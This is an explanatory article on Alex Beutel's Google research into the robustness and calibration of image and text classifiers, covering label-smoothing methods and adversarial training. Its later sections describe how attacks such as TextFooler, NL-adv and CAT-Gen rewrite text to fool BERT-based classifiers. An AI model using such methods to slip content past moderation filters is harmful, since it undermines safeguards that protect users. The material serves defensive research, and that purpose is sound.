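# Alex Beutel's Google research on the robustness and calibration of classifiers

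## What are robustness and calibration, and what did this research set out to do?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or internet comment, to one of a fixed set of classes and gives each class a probability. Classifiers built from neural networks have two common faults. Small deliberate changes to an input can make them misclassify it, and the probabilities they give are often too high. Alex Beutel, a computer scientist then at Google Research, worked on both faults with Yao Qin, Xuezhi Wang, Ananth Balashankar, Ed Chi and others, in papers that began to appear in 2020.

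Some of the papers deal with images and others with text, but their approach is much the same. The researchers kept the classifier's architecture and changed its training data by adding altered examples, changing the labels (the answers the model learns to reproduce), or both. They had to decide which label each example should have. An altered example usually keeps the original's label, but much of this research concerns cases where that is a mistake. The label may no longer fit if someone distorts a photograph of a cat until people can barely make out the cat, or swaps one word in an insulting comment.

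### Robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. In images the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured the adversarial robustness of a single image as the size of the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's prediction. If f(x) is the class that the model predicts for an input x, this is the size of the smallest δ for which

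$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x).$$

The size of an alteration δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Nobody can try every possible alteration, so the team used a standard attack that searches for a small δ by optimisation, and measured the size of the δ it found. The larger the δ needed to change the model's answer, the farther the image lies from the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the answer switches from one class to another.

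Text has no such measure of how much a change matters, since changing one word in ten may preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it. Researchers therefore usually test text classifiers by counting how often they are right on a collection of altered sentences.

A common defence is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples and training the model to classify them correctly. It is a special case of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples to the training set.

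A classifier can also fail without an adversary, because of distribution shift. This is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on, such as a change of camera or new slang. Qin and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It classified 79.2% of the clean test images correctly, but only 52.0% after corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather.

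### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts N predictions into K groups, or buckets, of similar confidence. For each bucket B<sub>k</sub> one takes the gap between the share of correct predictions, acc(B<sub>k</sub>), and the average confidence, conf(B<sub>k</sub>). The ECE is the average gap, with each bucket weighted by its share of the predictions:

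$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90. In the other 40 its confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.55. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, where zero would be perfect. The ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the second group's accuracy were 0.85, the model would be overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Those errors would partly cancel in an average of the signed differences, but the ECE would still be 0.09.

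Errors can still cancel out within a bucket, though. If a model assigns 0.80 confidence to equal numbers of two kinds of image, and is right every time on one kind and 60% of the time on the other, the bucket shows no calibration error. A model can therefore have a good ECE over a whole test set and still be seriously overconfident on a recognisable part of it.

The CIFAR-100 network above had an ECE of 0.061 on clean images and 0.182 on corrupted ones. It made many more mistakes on the corrupted images, and its confidence did not fall enough to match.

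### Why a deployed classifier needs both

A filter that enforces a website's content policy might delete a comment when it is at least 95% confident that the comment breaks the rules, and pass less certain cases to a human moderator. The filter needs robustness because people whose comments disappear will try other spellings and wordings. It also needs calibration, so that decisions made with at least 95% confidence are right at least 95% of the time. If only 80% of them are right, one deletion in five is a mistake that no moderator reviews.

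A model can have either property without the other. A filter that approves every comment with 99% confidence is perfectly robust in the sense defined above, since no alteration changes its answer. If one comment in ten breaks the rules, it is right 90% of the time and has an ECE of 0.09. (It is also useless, which is a reason to report accuracy next to both measures.)

A model that is well calibrated but not robust is a more realistic case. Temperature scaling, a standard repair for poor calibration, divides a trained model's scores by a constant tuned on separate data before converting them to probabilities. This changes how confident the model is, but not which class it ranks first. The model can therefore become much better calibrated and still misclassify every adversarial example it misclassified before.

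Qin and colleagues distinguish robustness, which concerns changes to a classifier's input, from calibration, which concerns the probabilities in its output. The decision boundary connects the two, because an image close to it can be pushed across by a small change and should therefore get a lower confidence score. The team set out to learn whether classifiers are also overconfident on images that are easily attacked.

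### What a label tells the model

Most classifiers learn from one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the label, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty on every example, including ambiguous ones.

Label smoothing, an older technique on which both image methods build, moves a little of the probability from the true class to the others. If p is the one-hot label, Z the number of classes and ε the amount of smoothing, the softened label is

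$$\tilde{p} = p\,(1-\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{Z}.$$

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The training loss is now lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.91. But ordinary label smoothing applies the same ε to the whole training set, so a clear photograph and an ambiguous one get equally soft labels. The two image methods, AR-AdaLS and AutoLabel, vary the softness between groups of examples.

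The choice of label matters more when the data has been altered. Most augmentation methods assume label invariance, meaning that an altered example keeps the true label of the original. This saves a lot of money because nobody has to label the new examples. But Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* that popular methods give one-hot labels even to images so distorted that human raters might be unsure of them. The model may then learn to be highly confident about inputs that look very different from its original training data.

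The problem is different for text, because an edit can change a sentence's true label while leaving the sentence perfectly clear. Softening the old label does not fix this.

### A forerunner: swapping identity words

Beutel and colleagues had already run into this difficulty in work on fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) begins with a classifier that scored comments for toxicity. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The second sentence is a counterfactual of the first, meaning a copy with one aspect changed. The team used methods from research on adversarial examples to try to bring the scores for such pairs close together.

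They trained networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled, and used a list of identity terms to make the swaps. One method was plain augmentation, which added the swapped comments to the training set under their original labels. Another, counterfactual logit pairing, added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

g(x) is the model's raw score for a comment x, before conversion to a probability, x′ is the swapped version of the comment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third method, blindness, replaced every listed identity term with the same placeholder.

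The team then measured the average change in toxicity probability when one identity term replaced another in short, non-toxic comments from a different forum. The gap was 0.140 for the ordinary model. Augmentation reduced it only to 0.127, while logit pairing with λ = 5 reduced it to 0.002 and gave both example sentences a score of 0.14. All the methods ranked toxic above non-toxic comments about equally well overall. For identity terms left out of training, logit pairing cut the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the model had mostly learned to treat the listed words alike.

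Some pairs should not get equal scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so the swap changes the true label. Garg and colleagues called such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They reasoned that these would be rarer among non-toxic comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to those comments. The gap on toxic comments still dropped from 0.241 to 0.029, so the model was giving nearly equal scores to many pairs that deserved different ones. This happened because the penalty had made the model's internal representations of the identity words more similar, and the model used those representations for every comment.

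The λ = 5 model missed more toxic comments. Among test comments with identity terms, it got 83 wrong that the ordinary model had classified correctly. One author judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20 comments that changed from wrong to right. On that one person's reading, enforcing equality where it did not hold could explain about a third of the new errors, but not the rest. Garg and colleagues left better ways of spotting asymmetric pairs to future work.

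### The papers and the people

The main papers, with their years of formal publication, are these:

- **2019:** Garg and colleagues' forerunner on counterfactual fairness, at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Sahaj Garg is the first author and Beutel the last of six.
- **2020:** *CAT-Gen*, at the language-processing conference EMNLP, on training text classifiers with machine-written attacks. Tianlu Wang is the first author and Beutel the seventh of eight.
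- **2021:** Qin and colleagues' paper on AR-AdaLS, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Yao Qin is the first author and Beutel the third of four.
- **2023:** Qin and colleagues' paper on AutoLabel, at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Qin is again the first author and Beutel the last of five.
- **2023:** *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, in the Findings of EMNLP, on labelling altered text without having people label all of it. Ananth Balashankar is the first author and Beutel the last of eight.
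- **2024:** *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, on imitating the attacks that people write. Aradhana Sinha is the first author and Beutel the last of six.

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is often a senior researcher who guided it. Consistent with this, Garg was an intern at Google at the time, and Beutel's CV lists both Garg and Balashankar among the students he mentored.

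Beutel worked at Google from August 2016 to June 2023, co-founding the Responsible ML team in Google Research and serving as its research lead. Beutel's CV divides the team's work into three areas: fairness; responsible recommendation and ranking; and robustness and safety in language and vision. The CV also lists a role as safety research lead for Bard, Google's chatbot, under the third area. Beutel now leads the Safety Research teams at OpenAI, according to Beutel's website.

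It is hard to tell how far these methods reached Google's products. Beutel claims more than 50 launches, but that figure covers all of his Google work, including recommendation and fairness, and his CV does not link AR-AdaLS, AutoLabel or the text methods to any particular product. The CV does list a patent application, with Qin and his other AutoLabel coauthors, for automatic label smoothing of augmented training data, which is AutoLabel's central idea. However, a patent application is not evidence that a product used the method.

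## Are easily attacked images also the ones a model is too sure about, and can softer labels fix that?

Qin and colleagues looked for the link in three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100, and the much larger ImageNet (1,000 classes). For each, they trained an ordinary classifier on one-hot labels and then attacked every test image. The attack, called CW after its inventors, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, succeeded on every image, so they could rank all the images by the size of the change needed to fool the classifier and split them into ten equal groups.

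The model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy in every group on all three collections. On the CIFAR collections, the gap was widest among the most easily attacked images and close to zero among the hardest to attack. The team also trained five copies of each model from different random starting points, and the copies' predictions varied most on the easily attacked images.

The general trend held on ImageNet, except that the very easiest images to attack were fairly well calibrated. The researchers guessed that a larger training set had reduced overfitting, but did not test this.

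Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since accuracy was lowest on the easily attacked images, which left the most room for overconfidence. If a model is right on 99% of a group, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most one percentage point, but at 70% accuracy the gap can reach 30 points. The finding isn't trivial, because a well-calibrated model would be less confident on such images, and on ImageNet the least robust group wasn't the worst calibrated. But it's unclear whether knowing that an image is easily attacked tells us much more than that it's hard to classify.

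### AR-AdaLS: one soft label for each group

The team's remedy, Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing (AR-AdaLS), teaches the model to be less certain about training images that are easy to attack. The simpler method of using the model's confidence to find difficult images doesn't work on training data, because a network can memorise those images and become nearly 100% confident about all of them.

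AR-AdaLS sorts the training images into ten groups by robustness, and does the same with a validation set, which is a set of labelled images kept out of training. Each training group r has its own target p<sub>r</sub> for the probability of the true class. All the targets start at 1, as in one-hot labels. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the algorithm compares confidence with accuracy on the matching validation group V<sub>r</sub> and adjusts the target:

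$$p_r \leftarrow p_r - \alpha\,\bigl[\mathrm{conf}(V_r) - \mathrm{acc}(V_r)\bigr]$$

The step size α controls how fast the labels change. Suppose there are ten classes, α is 0.005, and the model has 0.92 confidence and 0.82 accuracy on one validation group. The target for the correct class falls from 1 to 1 − 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.9995, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.0005 equally. If the gap lasted 100 epochs, the target would fall to about 0.95. But the gap should shrink as the labels soften, and the target stops moving once confidence matches accuracy. If the model becomes underconfident, the target rises again, but never above 1.

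The method has two versions. The simpler one ranks the images once, by attacking an ordinary model that has already been trained, and keeps that ranking throughout training. The other needs more computation because it attacks the model while it is still learning and ranks the images again, which the team did after 65 and 130 epochs on the CIFAR datasets. The team considered this too much computation for ImageNet. Neither version makes the finished model slower to use.

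### How much did calibration improve?

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are corrupted copies of the test photographs. The clean CIFAR results come from the version of AR-AdaLS that needs more computation, and the corrupted ones come from the version that needs less.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
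| One-hot labels | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | not reported | not reported |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 | not reported | not reported |
| Ensemble of one-hot models | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The comparison between one group and ten is the most informative, because both methods use the same update rule and only the second sorts images by robustness. Sorting reduced the error from 9.6 to 6.4 on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.0 to 6.9 on ImageNet-C. The paper doesn't test groups based on any other measure of difficulty, so it doesn't show that an adversarial attack is the best way to sort the images.

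Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two photographs with labels blended in the same proportion, did better on CIFAR-100. But its calibration depends heavily on how strongly it blends. In the later AutoLabel paper, Qin and colleagues found that mixup's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 with mild blending and 5.3 with strong blending, which made the model underconfident.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence after training, was also competitive. In the only reported comparison on corrupted images, which used CIFAR-100-C, it had an ECE of 14.0, compared with 14.2 for the version of AR-AdaLS that needs less compute and 13.2 for the version that needs more. These results are a weak case for retraining an existing model.

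AR-AdaLS uses robustness as a signal for choosing labels. Qin and colleagues did not show that the resulting models were any harder to attack.

### Why averaging calibrated models can backfire

An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained models. On ImageNet-C, a plain ensemble of five one-hot models had an ECE of 4.2, compared with 6.9 for a single AR-AdaLS model, but it takes five times as much compute to train and run. Combining the two methods by averaging five AR-AdaLS models gave an ECE of 5.1, which is worse than the plain ensemble.

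Averaging several models' predictions lowers confidence whenever the models disagree. Suppose three models each give 90% to their preferred answer, and two choose "cat" while the third chooses "dog" and gives "cat" 10%. The average probability for "cat" is about 63%. Averaging also tends to make the answers more accurate. Both changes improve the calibration of overconfident models, but they make well-calibrated ones underconfident.

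The team's solution, "AR-AdaLS of Ensemble", bases the update rule on the confidence and accuracy of the five models' averaged prediction, and trains all five on the same soft labels. If the average is underconfident, the labels become harder again. This produced the lowest errors on corrupted images, 4.4 on CIFAR-10-C and 4.0 on ImageNet-C. The margin was small, since an ensemble trained with ordinary label smoothing scored 4.6 on CIFAR-10-C and the plain ensemble scored 4.2 on ImageNet-C. The advantage was clearer on clean and lightly corrupted images, where averaging models with softened labels did the most harm.

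### AutoLabel: softer labels for more distorted images

AR-AdaLS changes the labels of clean photographs. AutoLabel applies the same idea to altered copies, which it groups by how distorted they are. AugMix puts a photograph through up to three random transformations and blends the result with the original, and AutoLabel groups these copies by the number of transformations and the original's share of the blend. For adversarial training, it groups them by the maximum size of the attack.

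After each epoch, AutoLabel distorts the validation images in the same way as each training group and checks the model's calibration on them. If Q<sub>n</sub> is the distorted validation set for group n, the target for the true class changes as follows:

$$p_n \leftarrow p_n - \alpha\,\mathrm{ECE}(Q_n)\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl[\mathrm{conf}(Q_n) - \mathrm{acc}(Q_n)\bigr]$$

The gap between average confidence and average accuracy now sets only the direction of the change, and the ECE sets its size. This matters when errors cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a group have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 50% confidence and 58% accuracy. The average gap is only 1 point, but the ECE is 9, so AutoLabel takes a step nine times as large as AR-AdaLS would with the same α. The larger step may not be better, because one target for the whole group can't correct errors in opposite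 directions. AutoLabel also stops the target from falling below the model's accuracy on the distorted validation images.

With AugMix, AutoLabel reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 10.9 to 4.2. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens all labels equally, reduced it to 6.5, about two thirds of that improvement. On ImageNet-C, AutoLabel reduced the ECE from 4.9 to 4.2, and label smoothing reduced it to 4.6. Qin and colleagues suspected that the gain was smaller because ImageNet is so large. They tested this by training on smaller portions of ImageNet, and found that calibration with one-hot labels got much worse and AutoLabel helped more.

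#### Adversarial training

Standard adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, and larger attacks during training make this worse. The team tried maximum changes of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then tested every model against attacks of up to 0.03. AutoLabel needs attacks of many sizes, so they also trained a comparison model on attacks of varied sizes with one-hot labels. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a maximum of 0.1:

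| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 61.6% | 42.6% |
| Varied attack sizes, one-hot labels | 81.4% | 43.0% |
| Varied attack sizes, AutoLabel | 85.2% | 48.5% |

Varying the attack size produced 19.8 of the 23.6 points gained on clean images. The labels mattered more under attack, where they accounted for 5.5 of the 5.9 points gained. They contributed more to clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where it rose from 40.0% to 52.9% with varied attacks and to 62.6% with AutoLabel.

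AutoLabel was not always the most robust choice. On CIFAR-10, with the attack's changes to the image limited to a maximum of 0.03, adversarial training with ordinary label smoothing got 52.3% right and AutoLabel got 50.1%, though AutoLabel was more accurate on clean images (90.0% against 86.7%). All the figures for accuracy under attack come from one family of attacks, so they are upper limits on robustness, and a stronger attack of the same size might fool the models more often.

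#### A rejection and a revision

Qin and colleagues presented AutoLabel as a poster at a 2021 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. ICLR, another leading conference, rejected a version of the paper, and the team quotes the decision in the preprint's appendix. The reviewers complained of limited novelty, small improvements over existing methods and too few experiments, and the team's reply did not persuade the chair.

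The authors replied that they had since fundamentally changed both the method and the experiments, applying AutoLabel to more kinds of augmentation and testing adversarial robustness. The revision addresses the complaint about too few experiments. The complaint about small gains still partly holds for ImageNet, where AutoLabel's ECE was only 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than label smoothing's.

#### When an image no longer shows anything

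Some distorted images no longer fit any class label. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues, including Beutel, cut photographs into patches and shuffled or rotated them until people could hardly recognise the subject. Vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches) often still named the original class with high confidence. Training a model to give every class equal probability on images with rotated patches raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 50.8% to 52.4%, and on clean images from 77.6% to 78.2%.

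### Do softer labels help a model know when to abstain?

Calibration is often used to help a system decide when it's likely to be wrong and should pass a case to a person. For that purpose, giving mistakes lower confidence than correct answers matters more than getting the exact probabilities right. Later research suggests that ordinary label smoothing makes this ranking worse.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image models that differed only in the amount of smoothing. They tested the models on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes, and kept each model's most confident 10% of predictions, which came to 9,088. The model trained on one-hot labels got 168 of these wrong, while the one trained with a smoothing strength of 0.1 got 470 wrong. Most of the additional mistakes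 were on sketches. Smoothing improved accuracy over the whole mixture, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Their explanation starts from the raw score that a model gives its top class. Compared with one-hot training, smoothing of strength ε with K classes adds a downward push on that score of

$$\varepsilon\,(1 - P_{\mathrm{error}}) - \varepsilon/K,$$

where P<sub>error</sub> is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and only 0.05 for one with a 50% chance. Smoothing therefore takes more confidence away from the predictions that deserve it. Xia and colleagues could undo most of the damage after training by rescaling each image's scores according to their overall size.

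They tested uniform smoothing, and AR-AdaLS might behave differently because it tends to use a larger ε for easily attacked images, where errors are more common. The push could therefore be stronger on the doubtful groups than on the safe ones. Within a group, every image still gets the same ε, and the original problem remains. Qin and colleagues did not test abstention on misclassified images, but they trained models on CIFAR-10 and measured how well uncertainty separated its images from those of CIFAR-100, which belong to other classes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, AR-AdaLS scored 0.885 and label smoothing 0.832. This is encouraging, but detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting misclassified ones.

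*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) also gives some support for varying the labels. Uniform smoothing softens every label equally, so it can't teach a model which items are doubtful. In the paper's experiments, a correlation that measures how well a model ranks items by uncertainty was 0.487 with one-hot labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 across strengths of uniform smoothing.

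### How far can the ECE figures be trusted?

ECE is still the most common measure of calibration, according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), but its value depends on how the predictions are divided into buckets. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that it also tends to be above zero for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, the share it gets right will typically differ from 80% by about three points by chance alone, and ECE counts that difference as an error. Better estimators help, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of a closely related, squared version of ECE can be reliable without assumptions about the data.

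This matters little for a fall from 16.7 to 6.4, but the difference between AR-AdaLS at 0.64 and temperature scaling at 0.80 on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is too small to be strong evidence.

A useless model can also have a low ECE. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that a model can score zero by ignoring the image and always reporting how common each class is. In that paper's experiments, calibrating models separately and then averaging them came second on the other measures but was among the worst methods on ECE. Ensembles ranked by ECE alone might therefore rank quite differently under another measure.

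### Is overconfidence still the problem?

The Google team tested distribution shift mainly with artificial corruptions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used more realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. A combination of label smoothing and a penalty on overconfident predictions usually gave the best calibration under shift when no correction was applied after training. Once they added a correction such as temperature scaling, no special training method consistently beat ordinary one-hot training. They did not test AR-AdaLS or AutoLabel, but their result suggests that methods like these, which change the training labels, should have to beat one-hot training followed by a good correction.

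Ensembles also performed well in the same study. Calibrating the models before averaging their predictions worked better on shifted images, while calibrating the average worked better on unshifted ones. The second result fits the Google team's finding that the average of well-calibrated models is underconfident on clean images.

Some newer networks are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on a large image collection, was underconfident on ImageNet, with an ECE of 9.4 points. Temperature scaling reduced that to 1.6. But on the most severely corrupted images, temperature scaling made the calibration of EVA, another newer network, worse by 3.4 points. They did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but suggested the network design, the pretraining data and heavy augmentation as possibilities.

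AR-AdaLS and AutoLabel could do little for a model like this. Both start from one-hot labels and cannot raise the target above 1, so if a model trained on one-hot labels is underconfident in every group, the update rule leaves the labels unchanged. However, the older pattern reappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration got worse as corruption made the models less accurate, even for ConvNeXt.

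## Does training on machine-written attacks make a text classifier robust?

Unlike a tiny change to a photograph's pixels, every change to a text is visible, and changing even one word can alter the meaning. Image attacks usually calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error most. As Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) noted in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, an attacker can't adjust words this way because there are no intermediate values between one word and another. Many attacks on text instead swap words for near-synonyms and assume that the correct label stays the same.

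### Swapping synonyms

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a popular attack of this kind that needs only the probabilities a classifier gives. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depends on it. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 words of similar meaning and discards those that are a different part of speech or would make the whole sentence too different from the original. If any remaining word flips the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it picks the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. On short film reviews, changing about one word in six cut the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 86.0% to 11.5%.

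The attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which later papers call NL-adv, makes 60 altered copies of a text. Then, for up to 20 rounds, it favours the copies that come closest to fooling the classifier, combines them in pairs and swaps another word in each result. It fooled the classifier on 97% of the film reviews the team attacked.

Both teams asked people to label the altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of answers matched the original sentiment, and Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on film reviews. But a review can keep its sentiment even if its meaning changes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and NL-adv 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic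 ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the team tightened TextFooler's similarity checks and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) also found that four widely used substitution methods often produced ungrammatical sentences or changed the meaning.

Early attempts at adversarial training with these attacks achieved little. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of their attacks to the training set. The resulting model classified nearly all of them correctly, but it was no harder to attack on new reviews. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output, its accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

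### CAT-Gen: rewriting the whole sentence

In *CAT-Gen*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to produce attacks that were more varied and natural. Their program rewrites a sentence by changing an attribute that should not affect its label. They used Amazon reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or negative, and changed the product category. A positive review of a knife, for example, should still be positive when it is rewritten to be about a phone case.

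The program first learns to copy reviews using two networks. The encoder turns a review into a list of numbers, and the decoder tries to reproduce the review from those numbers and a code for the product category. The team separately trains a classifier to recognise a review's product category.

Next, the team trains the program to rewrite reviews by replacing the category code, for instance "kitchen" with "phone", and adjusting the decoder until the category classifier labels its output as a phone review. These adjustments can't be calculated if the decoder picks a single word at each step, so during training it outputs weighted blends of words, with the weight gradually shifting towards one word.

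In the last stage, the program goes on the attack. It rewrites the review for every other category and keeps the version that most misleads the sentiment classifier. If y is the review's original sentiment, a its category and s<sub>a′</sub> the version rewritten for category a′, the program chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a}\,\bigl[-\log p(y \mid s_{a'})\bigr],$$

which is the category for which the classifier gives the original sentiment the lowest probability.

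One reviewer praised an "amazing knife" and had switched only after getting "tired of the same old knife". CAT-Gen rewrote the review to begin with "amazing case" and end with "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". The classifier labeled the original positive and the rewritten version negative.

CAT-Gen changed the text much more than TextFooler or NL-adv did. Its attacks had a BLEU-4 score of 38.8 against the original texts, compared with 68.9 for TextFooler and 64.3 for NL-adv. BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The team counted low overlap as diversity, though it can also mean that the meaning changed. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. CAT-Gen had lower perplexity than both other methods on two of three language models, while TextFooler's was slightly lower on the third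 (336.7 against 358.9).

The team also tested whether the attacks would fool a newly trained classifier. They collected attacks that had all fooled the original classifier, so its accuracy on them was zero, and trained another network of the same kind. The new network correctly classified 84.7% of the TextFooler attacks and 82.9% of the NL-adv attacks, so most of those had exploited quirks of one trained network. It correctly classified only 49.3% of the CAT-Gen attacks. A network of a different design did about as badly on them, at 51.5%.

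### Did CAT-Gen make the classifier robust?

Wang and colleagues then added each kind of attack to the training set and tested the resulting classifiers on attacks that they had kept back. Each column gives one classifier's percentage of correct answers:

| Tested on | No attacks added | TextFooler added | NL-adv added | CAT-Gen added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 91.9 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
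| TextFooler attacks | 84.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 84.4 |
| NL-adv attacks | 82.9 | 88.6 | 94.6 | 83.4 |
| CAT-Gen attacks | 49.3 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 92.5 |

Training on CAT-Gen's attacks almost eliminated the classifier's weakness to them without hurting its performance on ordinary reviews, but it barely helped against the other two attacks. Training on TextFooler's examples helped more against NL-adv, probably because both attacks swap synonyms. The table is therefore evidence of robustness to one source of attacks, not of robustness in general. The test was also easier than the one Jin and colleagues used, because nobody ran CAT-Gen again to look for new weaknesses in the retrained classifier.

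A second problem is that CAT-Gen assumes every rewritten review keeps its original sentiment, and Wang and colleagues report no human ratings to confirm this. In one of their examples, CAT-Gen turned a negative book review that complained of "lacking in good directions" into a kitchen review with the phrase "covered in good directions". The classifier labeled the new version positive, which counted as a successful attack, but a person might well label it positive too.

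If a rewrite changes the sentiment but keeps the original label, a classifier that reads it correctly will be marked wrong, even after retraining. Keeping only the successful attacks makes such cases more common in the test set. Suppose a retrained classifier judges the actual sentiment correctly 85% of the time, roughly its score on the rivals' attacks. It would score 49% on CAT-Gen's if about half of them had the wrong label. This is an inference, not an estimate of the true share, and the attacks may instead have exposed a weakness that many classifiers share. Without human labels, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The rise to 92.5% fits either explanation, because a classifier can also learn to reproduce wrong labels if the generator keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

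### Imitating human attackers

A more practical test is whether training on machine-written attacks helps a classifier withstand attacks written by people, who can rewrite as much as they like and learn from each other's successes. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues tested this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), using two collections of attacks that people had written in rounds. After each round, the collections' creators had trained a stronger model for people to attack in the next.

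In the first collection, ANLI, a classifier reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. People wrote statements to fool the classifier. Sinha and colleagues trained on the attacks from round 1 and treated those from rounds 2 and 3 as future attacks. The second collection contains hateful and harmless comments.

The researchers built two generators on the language model T5. They chose T5 because it is about as good at these tasks as BERT, the classifier they wanted to improve, so any gain would not come from a better model's knowledge. The first, direct imitation, learns from human-written attacks to write a new statement for a given passage and intended label.

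The second, imitation with controlled exploration (ICE), adds a small classifier that reads T5's internal activity and predicts the label of the text so far. Before each new word, the program adjusts T5 to reduce

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{copy}},$$

where the first term is the small classifier's error on the intended label, the second measures how far the text departs from the human attack, and λ sets the balance between them. Because human attacks are too difficult for such a simple classifier, the team trained it on the same attacks that they then asked the system to vary. As a result, ICE mostly remixes phrases it has seen. From one statement about the growth of Nassau County's population and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort, it produced the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

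The table gives accuracy on ANLI, in per cent. All the classifiers were also trained on the human attacks from round 1. "Ordinary examples" are sentence pairs not written as attacks, and BERT-Attack and CT-GAN are other attack generators.

| Machine-written examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
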